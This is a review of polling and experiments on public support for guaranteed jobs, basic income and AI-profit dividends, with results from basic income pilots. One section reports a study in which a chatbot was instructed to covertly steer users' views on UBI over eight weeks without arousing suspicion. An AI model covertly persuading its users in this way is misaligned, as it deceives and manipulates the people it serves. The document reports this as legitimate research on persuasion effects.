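Two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to imagine a future in which AI handles most tasks. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 52% preferred a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" and 39% a "Guaranteed Income Society". Perrigo (2026) reports in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* that the other 9% had no preference. Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only by 47% to 41% in North America. People who were struggling financially also preferred jobs, except those who disliked their current job, who were about evenly split.

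The respondents came from an online panel, and 67% of them were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. The wording may also have favored the jobs option. It described the jobs society as having shorter hours and better conditions, but said work was "no longer central" in the income society. Many people would choose better working conditions over losing something central to their lives, regardless of their views on a monthly payment.

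Americans preferred jobs to direct income support in a March 2026 survey of about 6,600 people by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that 54% wanted the government to prioritize creating good-paying jobs for workers who lose theirs to AI, while 17% preferred direct income support, 15% wanted no intervention and 14% were unsure. Jobs led by at least 36 points among Kamala Harris's voters, Donald Trump's voters and swing voters.

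This wording also favours jobs. The jobs were "good-paying", while the income would only let people "meet their basic needs", so someone who cared only about money would have chosen the job.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, attacks the Blue Rose report on other grounds. It objects most strongly to a political advertisement Blue Rose tested, which claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF is right that mainstream economic research doesn't support a figure anywhere near that high. But Blue Rose presents its advertising tests separately from its question about jobs and income, so this objection isn't a good reason to dismiss the 54% to 17% result.

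In an earlier survey, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans about a more extreme case, in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Respondents again preferred a job guarantee to a UBI, according to *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* by Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris were more inclined towards a UBI, and middle-aged people were more evenly split than the young or the old.

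Few respondents liked the prospect of being free to pursue their own interests instead of working. Young people and non-voters liked it more than others did, but even in those groups fewer than 30% thought it would be a good thing. Most respondents thought jobs provide dignity and purpose.

It isn't obvious what a job guarantee would mean if machines did almost everything that employers will pay for. The state would have to find people tasks that machines could do faster or better, or tasks valued because a human does them, such as keeping lonely people company. Respondents may instead have pictured a job like the ones they know.

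### Most people who want the income also want the jobs

People choose between jobs and income partly because surveys ask them to. Lehner (2026), in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, avoided forcing that choice by asking each of 1,215 unemployed people in Austria about each policy separately, in a telephone survey in mid-2021.

Under the job scheme, anyone out of work for more than a year could take a publicly funded job in local non-profit work. Under the income scheme, everyone would receive a fixed, unconditional monthly sum in place of existing social benefits. Each respondent heard the same amount for both schemes, chosen at random from three.

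| Monthly pay or income after tax | Supported guaranteed jobs | Supported guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000, about the average unemployment benefit | 73% | 53% |
| €1,500, a low wage | 88% | 63% |
| €2,000, which Lehner calls a living wage | 91% | 71% |

Guaranteed jobs were more popular than a guaranteed income at every amount, but the two groups of supporters overlapped heavily. At €2,000, about 70% of respondents supported both schemes, 21% supported only the jobs and 1% supported only the income.

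A guaranteed income had to pay €2,000 a month to be about as popular as guaranteed jobs that paid €1,000. The schemes differed in other ways, so we shouldn't conclude that respondents valued having work at €1,000 a month. People who took the jobs would have kept their existing benefits, while the income would have replaced them, so someone with a disabled child and generous benefits could reasonably fear losing out. The income would also have gone to people with well-paid jobs.

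Unemployed people probably support both schemes more than other voters do. Lehner cites a 2016 survey in which about 46% of all Austrians supported a basic income. His results are more useful for showing how support for one scheme relates to support for the other than for predicting how a country would vote.

### A share of what AI earns

A government could use a share of AI profits to pay for guaranteed jobs, so the two options compete only when it pays the money out to everyone as a dividend. Americans seem to like such a dividend much more than "income support".

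When asked who should own robots and AI systems, respondents in the Blue Rose survey of 12,000 people most often said that every citizen should own an equal share. A larger proportion thought the public should share in AI companies' profits. Trump voters favoured private ownership somewhat more than Democrats did, but still preferred broad sharing.

JUST Capital, which surveys Americans about how companies behave, found that 65% thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support was 75% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership and other structural changes.

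In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults which of seven ideas they wanted policymakers to adopt, letting them choose as many as they liked. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that about 40% chose a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans, 37% chose free retraining, 36% chose easier access to unemployment benefits, and 9% chose doing nothing. The top three are too close to rank with confidence, but the dividend drew about as much support as retraining.

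Americans put a universal cash payment at the top of Verasight's list, but only 17% chose direct income support in Blue Rose's poll. Part of the explanation is that Verasight's list did not include a job guarantee. The payments also had different names and sources. Blue Rose described the government giving people money to meet their basic needs, which sounds like welfare. Verasight described a dividend from companies that had grown rich, which anybody could accept without admitting to being needy.

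The Collective Intelligence Project's survey suggests why people might feel entitled to such a dividend. Asked why the benefits of AI should be shared, 46% of respondents said it was because AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for the use of their personal data. The most popular reason is also the one that best fits equal payments, although Europeans were about evenly divided between shared knowledge and compensation.

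### Half of the stock

The most radical version of this idea to reach the US Congress is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders explains that the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock rather than cash. In effect, an investor's 10% stake in a company would shrink to 5%, and the public would own half of the company. The fund would hold voting shares and seats on company boards, and its revenue would go to public goods and cash payments to Americans.

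Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the transfer in the same month, and 69% supported it, as did 81% of those aged 18 to 29. Support was slightly lower, at 64%, when the question named Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, according to HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. With his name in the question, 48% of Republicans were still in favour.

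OpenAI has proposed a milder alternative, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would start with donated shares and could pay citizens directly (Fortune, 2026). Both plans could produce a dividend, but Sanders would force the companies to hand over the stock and give the government a say in running them. A poll that asked only about a public fund could therefore attract supporters of two very different policies. Verasight's question reduced this ambiguity by specifying the compulsory transfer of half the stock.

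Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists the usual objections, including that the transfer would violate property rights and discourage investment. Respondents who had never thought about the policy may not have considered either objection. Naming Sanders as the policy's author tests whether people reject it because they dislike him. Telling them that their pension fund owns some of the stock would be a stronger test.

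The result is also hard to reconcile with experiments in which people let others keep the rewards of risky investments. Perhaps people think differently about fortunes this large, or perhaps they would be more sympathetic to investors after hearing the case for them.

### What happens when people hear the other side

CSAIP, an organisation that combines opinion research with policy design, has made the largest attempt to measure support after a debate. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey with Blue Rose Research that tested 79 economic policies, from wage insurance to a sovereign wealth fund. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option.

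After the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents. Forty-eight had net support of at least 15 points, which meant about 57.5% or more in favour because nobody could be undecided. The top 12 had net support of at least 40 points, or at least 70% in favour.

CSAIP sorted the policies into four groups, and those concerned with jobs and training were significantly more popular than those concerned with taxes, income support or ownership. Americans strongly supported retraining, compensation for workers affected by automation, and strengthening the existing safety net. The weaker result for ownership is a reason to be careful with the 69% for Sanders's stock transfer, although a group's average doesn't show how popular that particular policy would have been.

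CSAIP suggests people know least about how tax and ownership policies would deal with disruption from AI. Unfamiliarity, rather than the word "AI", may also explain why policies that mentioned AI were less popular. Of those 48 policies, 31 had majority support. If CSAIP counted majorities in the same way throughout, 30 of the 31 policies that didn't mention AI must have had majority support. Those were mostly meant as baselines and were probably more familiar.

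This is still an easier test than a real campaign. Each side's argument was only about a sentence long, and nobody saw months of advertisements or learned how the policy would affect their own taxes. CSAIP itself warns that some policies large enough for the problem "face an uphill battle" to win public support.

### Why UBI wins some polls and loses others

Pollsters have often asked Americans about UBI, or something like it, without making them choose between it and another policy. Gallup did so in 2018, as did Verasight in 2023 (*More Americans support Universal Basic Income than oppose it*). LRP's *MGI National Survey Summary Memo* covers another such poll, for Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, which campaigns for these payments. In 2026, the progressive polling group Data for Progress asked about a UBI funded by AI companies, and Kendal and McPherrin reported a similar poll by Rasmussen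 for their employer, the free-market Heartland Institute.

| Poll | What respondents judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2018 | An income for workers who lose their jobs to AI | 48% |
| Verasight, 2023 | A federal UBI, with no funding mentioned | 60% |
| LRP, 2024 | A federal guaranteed income programme | 62% |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | A UBI funded by a tax on AI companies | 59% |
| Kendal and McPherrin, 2026 | A UBI funded by a tax on technology companies | 62% |

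The questions differ too much to show whether support has risen since 2018. Gallup called its policy a UBI, although only displaced workers would have received it. In a review, the Jain Family Institute (2022), which researches cash transfers, points out that the policy details behind the various names for guaranteed income are often unclear and recommends that pollsters spell them out.

People have to guess some details of these policies, including the amount of money. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that voters would support either a job guarantee or a UBI if AI caused the harms many of them fear. But Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, notes that one voter may be thinking of $15,000 a year and another of $50,000.

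The number of answer options also affects measured support. In 2023, Verasight reported that 60% of respondents agreed and 40% disagreed, with none undecided. If 15% had been unsure and had split evenly between the two answers, only about 53% of respondents would have agreed with any conviction.

The biggest reason that UBI does badly in some polls is that they make people choose between it and another policy. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 50 like both a job guarantee and a UBI, 30 like only the job guarantee, 10 like only the UBI and 10 like neither. Asked about each policy separately, 80 support the job guarantee and 60 support the UBI. If they have to choose, and 40 of the 50 who like both prefer the job guarantee, it gets 70 votes and the UBI gets 20, even though nobody has changed their mind. Polls of these voters could therefore lead to headlines that most Americans want a UBI or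 that hardly any do.

Data for Progress found a similar pattern when it asked about four uses of a tax on AI companies. Job training and job creation each had 74% approval, followed by unemployment insurance at 70% and UBI at 59%. Respondents could approve of all four, but the government might not be able to afford them all.

People also approve of policies readily in these polls, so the order of the policies is more informative than the percentages. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a survey of working-class voters in which 84% supported free retraining for displaced workers and 79% supported making companies share their gains from AI with staff. The least popular idea, an unemployment fund paid for by companies that replace workers with AI, still had 69% support.

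### Who pays, who asks and what comes first

Support for a guaranteed job can depend on who pays for it. In March 2026, Verasight asked about a federal guarantee of a job for any American who wants one. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* reports that 65% were in favour if people earning more than $200,000 a year paid for it, and 75% if only people earning more than $1 million did. This may be because more people expect to earn $200,000 one day than $1 million.

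Gallup found the same pattern when it asked about an income for displaced workers. Of those who supported it, 80% thought companies should pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% would have paid more themselves. Since supporters were 48% of the sample, about 22% of Americans both wanted the programme and were willing to help fund it.

Taxing AI companies is politically convenient because it doesn't divide voters by party. In Blue Rose's March survey, 49% wanted to fund help for displaced workers through a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27% preferred a wealth tax on people with more than $50 million. Harris and Trump voters supported the AI tax almost equally, but the wealth tax appealed to 33% of Harris voters and 20% of Trump voters.

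A poll's sponsor seems to affect the result less than one might expect. A campaign for guaranteed income and a free-market think tank both found 62% support. The think tank isn't an obvious supporter of UBI, although a high figure could help it warn its readers. Sponsors may have more influence over which questions are asked. The conservative American Enterprise Institute, for example, asked more than 2,000 adults whether people who aren't disabled should have to work or look for work to receive welfare. According to the Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* (2026), 75% were in favour and 22% against.

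Many people must support both work requirements for welfare and a UBI, so supporting work requirements doesn't necessarily mean rejecting unconditional cash. If 75% of a population support work requirements and 59% support a UBI, at least 34% support both. They may not notice the conflict, or they may think that their taxes pay for welfare but wouldn't pay for an AI-funded UBI.

Question order could also affect the answers, for example if people heard about a job guarantee first and then judged a guaranteed income against it. Lehner randomised the order and found that it made no difference. But unemployed people have probably thought harder than most about how they want the government to help them, and people with weaker opinions may be easier to sway.

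### Do people want work, or do they distrust the promise of income?

Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, gave Perrigo two explanations for the preference for jobs. One is that people find meaning and connection through work. The other is that they trust work to help them get ahead more than they trust the AI economy to provide a good, stable income. A government could overcome that distrust by making the income more secure, but this would not replace the meaning and connection people find in work.

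In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, people who chose the jobs society mostly explained their choice by talking about identity, purpose and companionship, which suggests that they value work. Although 67% of all respondents thought their job made a meaningful contribution to the world, only 27% thought it was a good job by their own standards, so those who chose the jobs society weren't simply defending the jobs they had.

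People seem to value work itself less when they are asked about money. In Jacobs's study of what workers value about their jobs, about three quarters said they would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. Lehner's unemployed respondents became much more willing to take a guaranteed job once it paid more than the average unemployment benefit. If they had mainly wanted purpose, the extra €500 should have mattered less to them.

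Many people also distrust leaders and governments. In Blue Rose's polling, 56% of Americans distrusted leaders who say that AI will create economic gains for everyone, and 36% trusted them. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to bring economic growth but not jobs. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 56% distrusted their own government, and the most common worry about a fund for sharing AI wealth was corruption.

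In that survey, 57% of respondents said they would want free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs, and only 10% said they would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. If so, people may prefer cash when the alternative is letting officials spend the money.

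The government would have to guarantee jobs as well as incomes, so distrust of government can't easily explain why people prefer guaranteed jobs unless a job seems harder to take away. That is plausible, since a worker has a contract and can go on strike, while a monthly payment could be cut in the next budget. Suppose a woman thinks a job paying $1,500 a month has a 90% chance of still existing in ten years, but an income of $2,000 a month has only a 50% chance. She could sensibly choose the job even if she hated working. Respondents may also have assumed that a "guaranteed job" would be with a private employer.

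Some people may care less about having work themselves than about everyone else having to work. The reciprocity objection to UBI and the fear that other people would waste their lives both reflect this concern. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, three quarters of Indonesian participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, compared with 10% of Buddhist participants across all countries.

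A better experiment could separate these motives. Researchers could offer everyone a hypothetical choice between a job and an income with the same pay, and vary the details at random. For some respondents, parliament would vote on the income every year, while for others it would come from a fund that they owned and nobody could take away. If 60% chose the job in the first case and 40% in the second, distrust would account for 20 percentage points of the preference. The job could also be either useful or pointless, because people who want purpose shouldn't want a pointless one. Finally, respondents could choose for themselves and for a stranger. If they took the income but assigned the stranger a job, their support for jobs probably wouldn't come from a love of work.

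People's choices between real offers would be more convincing evidence of what they prefer. Lehner cites a job guarantee pilot in the Austrian town of Marienthal, where long-term unemployed people were very willing to work, but the pilot didn't offer them the same money without working.

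## Which features of a cash transfer win or lose support?

Polls about a UBI usually leave out details that matter a lot to people, such as who pays for it. When researchers vary those details, support can range from a clear majority to about a quarter of the public.

Busemeyer and Rinscheid (2025), in *Between ideology and self-interest*, asked 4,500 people in Germany to each rate three basic income schemes from 0 to 10. The schemes varied at random on five features. Some came with conditions, so not all were UBIs in the strict sense.

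| Feature | What people liked more | What people liked less |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly amount | €1,200 or €1,600 | €400 |
| Who receives the payment | Each adult | Adults and children, or the household as a whole (both only slightly less popular) |
| Eligibility | German citizens, or long-term residents too | Anyone who has lived in Germany for a year |
| Conditions | None | Being unemployed or looking for work, training, or volunteering |
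| Funding | Higher taxes on the rich | Higher value-added tax (VAT) |

Busemeyer and Rinscheid estimate that 61% would support a scheme with all the most popular features, and 26% would support one with all the least popular. In a 2016 survey that described a standard UBI, 45% of Germans supported it, so the details can apparently raise support as well as lower it.

### How much, and for how long

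Germans preferred €1,200 a month to €400, but €1,600 was no more popular than €1,200. The €400 payment was less than the basic benefit for long-term unemployed people, which gave a single person about €450 a month plus help with rent. The official poverty line for someone living alone was €1,250. People seem to want a payment that someone could roughly live on, and may worry about the cost of anything higher. Larger payments appealed more to poorer respondents than to richer ones.

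Americans may prefer a smaller payment. The Jain Family Institute cites a 2017 survey in which 48% preferred a UBI of $500 a month and 20% preferred $1,000. Respondents may have thought of the money as an addition to their wages. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they would want for people without wages.

People may also be more willing to support temporary payments than permanent ones. The institute reviewed polls up to early 2021 and put American support for a permanent $1,000 a month at between 40% and 50%, and support for regular payments during the pandemic at 60% to 65%. The questions differed, so the gap is only approximate, but it suggests that some people who accept cash payments in an emergency would oppose permanent ones, which people would need if their occupations disappeared.

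### Everyone, or only the poor?

A UBI also goes to people who don't need it, which seems to put off some of its natural supporters. *The Paradox of Universality* (Rincón García, 2021) found that left-wing people in Finland and Spain favoured universal payments more than others did, but still preferred means-tested ones. The core supporters of universal payments wanted more redistribution and also believed that paying everyone was the more effective way to achieve it.

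That belief isn't obviously right, because the tax that funds the payment also affects people's incomes. Suppose three people earn nothing, €2,000 and €4,000 a month. The government gives each of them €500 and funds this with a 25% tax on earnings, which raises €1,500. They end up with €500, €2,000 and €3,500. A means-tested scheme that takes €500 from the highest earner and gives it to the person with nothing would leave all three with the same incomes. But under the universal scheme, the person on €4,000 also gets a cheque, so a voter who notices the cheque and forgets the tax will think the scheme wastes money on the rich.

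### Recent immigrants

In conjoint experiments in Finland and Switzerland, people in both countries also tended to favour generous basic income schemes that limited non-nationals' access (Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont, 2019, *Citizens’ Opinions About Basic Income Proposals Compared*). Support for a basic income was higher in Finland.

In Germany, length of residence mattered more than citizenship. Support was similar for a scheme limited to citizens and one that included long-term residents, but it dropped significantly if people qualified after only a year of residence. The drop was especially large among right-wing respondents, including supporters of the populist AfD party.

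This fits the identity criterion for deservingness, since someone who has lived in Germany for many years may seem more like "one of us" than someone who has just arrived. But long-term residents have probably also paid more tax, so people may be thinking about reciprocity instead. An experiment could separate the two by varying years of residence and years of tax payments independently. Either way, a government could probably reassure voters by requiring several years of residence, without excluding all foreigners.

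### Asking for something in return

According to Busemeyer and Rinscheid's summary, earlier experiments in Finland, Switzerland, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands generally found more support for a basic income when recipients had to meet a condition, such as training, volunteering or being willing to work.

A larger experiment on unemployment benefits gives a better idea of how much such conditions matter. For *Conditional Generosity and Deservingness in Public Support for European Unemployment Risk Sharing*, Baute, Nicoli and Vandenbroucke (2022) surveyed 15,602 people in 13 EU countries in late 2018. Respondents chose between plans for a European scheme that would help countries pay unemployment benefits in a crisis. Taking benefits away from people who refused a suitable job offer raised a plan's chance of being chosen by 10.2 percentage points, compared with having no conditions. Adding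 a requirement to apply for at least one job a week left the effect about the same, at 9.6 points. Raising the minimum benefit from 40% to 70% of a person's last wage added 15.3 points.

The most popular plans were both generous and conditional. Hardly any plan with the 40% benefit had majority support, and nearly all the plans with majority support imposed some condition. The stricter rule also seemed to matter more when benefits were higher. It raised support by 7.4 points at the 40% benefit and 11.4 points at 70%, although this difference disappeared when respondents rated the plans instead of choosing between them.

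Conditions appealed more to people who thought the unemployed were undeserving, for example because they believed most unemployed people don't try to find a job. These respondents preferred lower benefits, but conditions made them more willing to accept a generous plan.

The stricter rule, which required weekly applications, won no extra support. Those applications would achieve little if AI made jobs scarce, so a government could drop them and keep the duty to accept a suitable offer. But with jobs scarce, few people would receive an offer, and voters might not care much for a rule that rarely applied.

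Conditions can also affect who takes the money. *Are Conservatives Less Likely Than Liberals to Accept Welfare?* (2022) reports a natural field experiment on American food stamps. Conservatives and liberals were equally likely to enrol when the programme had a work requirement, but conservatives were less likely to enrol when it didn't. Some conservatives who lost their jobs to AI might therefore turn down unconditional cash.

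Germany was an exception, because unconditional schemes were the most popular there. Busemeyer and Rinscheid suspect a reaction against the Hartz reforms of 2005, which put strong pressure on unemployed people to take jobs or training and became deeply unpopular. Poorer respondents disliked conditions more than richer ones did, perhaps because they thought they might one day have to meet them. Conservative voters were more supportive of conditions, but AfD supporters were not, so support for conditions didn't simply follow the left-right divide.

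The wording may also have contributed. Limiting the payment to people who are unemployed or looking for work excludes anyone with a steady job. Workers could have disliked the condition for that reason, whatever they thought unemployed people should do.

### Participation income

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income in 1996. If AI left too few jobs, people could still qualify through unpaid activities, which would partly address the objection of voters who don't want to pay others to do nothing. Busemeyer and Rinscheid cite research in which the idea was very popular, but their own respondents preferred a transfer with no conditions to one that required volunteering.

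The main objection is that checking what people do would be expensive and intrusive. A payslip proves that someone has a job, but to find out whether a woman spends twenty hours a week looking after her father, an official has to take her word for it, ask for evidence she may not have, or visit her home. If ten million people claimed the payment and each case took an hour a year, the checks would take about 6,000 full-time officials.

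Officials would also make mistakes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claimants are doing what they say and 50 aren't, and officials judge 90% of each group correctly. They would refuse 45 of the 50 false claims, but also 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of the refusals would be wrong.

A government could avoid most of these problems by accepting a signed statement, but that would make the payment almost a UBI. Voters who wanted a real condition might feel cheated, or they might be satisfied, since Baute and colleagues' respondents did not prefer the stricter of two rules. But people could lose their benefit even under the milder rule, so this finding is weak evidence that a signature would be enough.

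### What it replaces, and who pays

Right-wing respondents in Rincón García's research were significantly more favourable to universal payments if a UBI replaced the core of universal welfare. Winning their support this way could leave people without wages worse off, because they might lose services that were worth more to them than the cash.

In Germany, taxing the rich was by far the most popular way to fund a basic income, ahead of cutting other benefits and raising carbon taxes. Raising VAT, which everyone pays when they shop, was the least popular. Few people consider themselves rich, so most can expect to receive the money without paying the tax. High earners and supporters of the FDP, a pro-business party, were much less enthusiastic about taxing the rich.

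The experiment could offer respondents €1,600 a month paid for by the rich, whether or not a tax on the rich could raise enough. The results show who people would like to fund the payment, but people might choose a smaller payment if they knew how high the taxes would have to be. Polls that name a tax on AI companies have the same weakness.

### Persuading conservatives

A cash transfer can win support through changes to the policy or better arguments for it. Conservatives need the most persuading. *Can Conservatives Be Persuaded?* (Yeung, 2022) cites survey data showing that 84% of American conservatives opposed a UBI in 2020, while 72% of liberals favoured one.

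Yeung tested two arguments for a universal basic income (UBI) on 2,530 Americans in September 2021. Everyone read a short description of the policy. One group also read that it would create a level playing field and make people more self-reliant, and another that it would limit government and reduce bureaucracy. On a scale from 0 to 6, conservatives' average support was 1.28 with no argument, 1.36 with the self-reliance argument and 1.39 with the limited-government argument, and these differences could easily be due to chance. In every group, nearly half of the conservatives explained their views by saying that a UBI would discourage work. Most also associated it with the Democrats, although the text didn't mention a party and many of them had never heard of a UBI.

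Describing a UBI as a way to advance financial freedom worked better than Yeung's arguments. *Mitigating welfare related prejudice and partisanship among US conservatives with moral reframing* reports three online experiments with 1,888 American adults. The financial freedom message increased conservatives' support by 0.36 standard deviations, which would be about 0.6 points on Yeung's scale. Yeung's arguments raised support by only about 0.1 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so the difference between the studies is probably not due to chance alone.

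The wording may explain it, but it is hard to say how. Telling people that a UBI makes recipients self-reliant may lead them to object that free money does the opposite, whereas few people would deny that a UBI gives recipients more freedom.

### Arguments against, and facts about inequality

Arguments against a UBI seem to have more effect than arguments for it. *Measuring and Framing Support for Universal Basic Income* (Jordan, Ferguson and Haglin, 2022) surveyed 3,600 Americans on an online work platform in November 2019, apparently in the same survey that Haglin and colleagues used to study fear of automation. Reading that a UBI would be much too expensive lowered support by about 0.4 points out of 5 among conservative Republicans and about 0.7 among conservative Democrats. The argument that it would reward laziness had a less certain effect, and liberals didn't respond to either argument.

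The two arguments in favour had no detectable effect on any group. One was that a UBI would help with unemployment caused by automation, and the other was that it would make society fairer by reducing the inequality automation caused. Supporters would probably use both if AI caused mass layoffs, and the arguments might be more convincing then than in 2019, when most people had little experience of AI.

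Telling people about inequality doesn't seem to raise support for a UBI either. Lindner, Mijs and colleagues (2023), in *Does informing citizens about the non-meritocratic nature of inequality bolster support*, divided 1,630 Dutch people into three groups. They told one group that the poorest half of the population owns almost none of the country's wealth and that children of wealthy parents are twice as likely to become rich. They told another about discrimination against ethnic minorities, and gave a control group something unrelated to read. Neither set of facts measurably changed support for a UBI. But the facts about wealth did raise support, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, for government action to reduce income differences.

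People can therefore become more convinced that inequality is unfair without concluding that everyone should get a monthly payment. If the same is true of AI, evidence that its owners were lucky might increase support for taxing them but not for spending the money on a UBI. Rincón García likewise found that scientific evidence didn't change support for policy proposals.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

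Most of these messages were only a few sentences long, so they might have had more effect if people had heard them repeatedly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot instructed to argue against their view of a UBI whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This changed support for a UBI of $1,500 a month by only about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance.

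One reason is that a UBI rarely came up. After the first five weeks, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, but the chatbot still never mentioned a UBI to 40% of this group.

Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. This moved support by 21 points in the intended direction. Supporters moved away from a UBI nearly twice as far as opponents moved towards it, which fits Jordan and colleagues' finding that negative arguments are stronger.

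The 21-point effect may be temporary, since the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about 60% of a persuasive chatbot's effect remained after three weeks. If the effect on opinion of a UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 13 points in that time.

### Design or messaging?

So far, the design of a cash transfer has changed opinion more than messaging has, except when someone has a whole conversation about the policy. In the German experiment, the most and least popular schemes were 35 points apart. This gap exaggerates what a government could gain from better design, because the two schemes differed in several ways at once and nobody would deliberately propose the least popular one. But most of the short arguments for a UBI had no measurable effect.

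The experiments probably also overstate how much a plan's design would matter in a campaign. Respondents read a list of features just before giving their opinion, and nobody tells them the plan would fail. Real voters might never learn that the rich would pay for the plan, or might not believe it.

A cash transfer's design also affects which arguments its opponents can use. Requiring several years of residence, for example, makes it harder to claim that the money will go to new arrivals, and asking for some activity in return makes it harder to call recipients lazy. The objection that a UBI costs too much is harder to avoid, because people also want a payment large enough to live on.

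## What did basic income pilots find, and did they change minds?

Basic income trials have found small effects on work. In Finland and Germany, recipients were about as likely to have a job as people who didn't get the money, and in the most thorough American trial they were slightly less likely. The American payments barely changed recipients' politics, although recipients came to value work a little more.

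None of the three trials tested a full UBI, because each paid a selected group for only two or three years.

| | Finland | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2017 to December 2018 | November 2020 to October 2023 | Three years from June 2021 |
| Recipients | 2,000 unemployed people | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone |
| Monthly payment | €560 | $1,000 | €1,200 |
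| Control group | About 173,000 people on ordinary unemployment benefits | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people who got no basic income |
| Effect on work | None in the first year, slightly more work later | Participation 4.1 percentage points lower | No detectable change in employment |
| Effect on well-being | Better in a survey near the end | Better in the first year only | Better mental health |

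### Finland: the same money with fewer rules

The Finnish trial changed the conditions on people's benefits more than the amount. The government randomly picked 2,000 people receiving unemployment benefits from Kela, the national benefits agency. They couldn't refuse to take part, so the results don't depend on who volunteered. The €560 payment was about as much as they had already been getting, but they no longer had to look for work and kept the money if they found a job.

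Finland's basic income trial made taking a job much more worthwhile financially. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022) calculate in *Removing welfare traps* that it lowered the participation tax rate for full-time work, the share of a new wage lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits, by 23 percentage points. Someone taking a job at €2,000 a month would therefore keep €460 more of each month's wage. According to the Finnish research institute VATT, no realistic national policy could improve incentives by as much. Yet in the first year, recipients didn't work measurably more days than the control group.

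The better incentives should have increased work, but the end of compulsory job search could have reduced it, so the two effects may have cancelled out. But many recipients kept using employment services after officials stopped requiring it, which is some evidence that they hadn't given up on finding a job.

The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) gives slightly better figures for the twelve months from November 2017. Recipients worked 78 days on average, about six more than the control group. However, Finland tightened its rules for unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, which affected the two groups differently, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the basic income.

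Recipients also reported less stress and loneliness, more satisfaction with their lives, and more trust in other people and in institutions. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, so some of the difference may come from who chose to reply.

### The United States: $1,000 a month for three years

The research organisation OpenResearch led the American trial around Chicago and Dallas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped fund it, and two nonprofits made the payments. Participants' household incomes averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so an extra $1,000 a month raised them by about 40%. The control group's $50 a month helped keep people answering questions, and 96% of participants completed the last main survey.

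*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that the payments lowered labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The payments lengthened the average spell between jobs by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months in the control group. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about pay and working conditions and could rule out even small improvements in the jobs people had. This goes against the hope that unconditional cash lets people hold out for a better job.

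Recipients felt better about their lives in the first year, but by the second they were no happier than the control group. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) similarly found large improvements in stress and food security that soon faded.

### Germany: people with steady lives

In Germany the money came from Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that campaigns for basic income and relies mostly on small donations. Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *Study design* lists 122 recipients, of whom the researchers analysed 107. According to the broadcaster DW, everyone in the study had a net income of between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. Nobody was unemployed at the start, so this trial shows how cash affects people who are already fairly settled.

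*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used records that employers send to the social security system, which are more reliable than people's own accounts. Recipients were just as likely as the control group to have a job. They reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3% switched to part-time work, though that could be due to chance. About 3% more of the recipients were in training or education. The government lost around €90 a month per recipient in taxes and contributions, or 7.5% of the payment, but the true loss could be zero.

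*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, reports that recipients had better mental health and saved about a third of the money, or around €14,400 each over three years.

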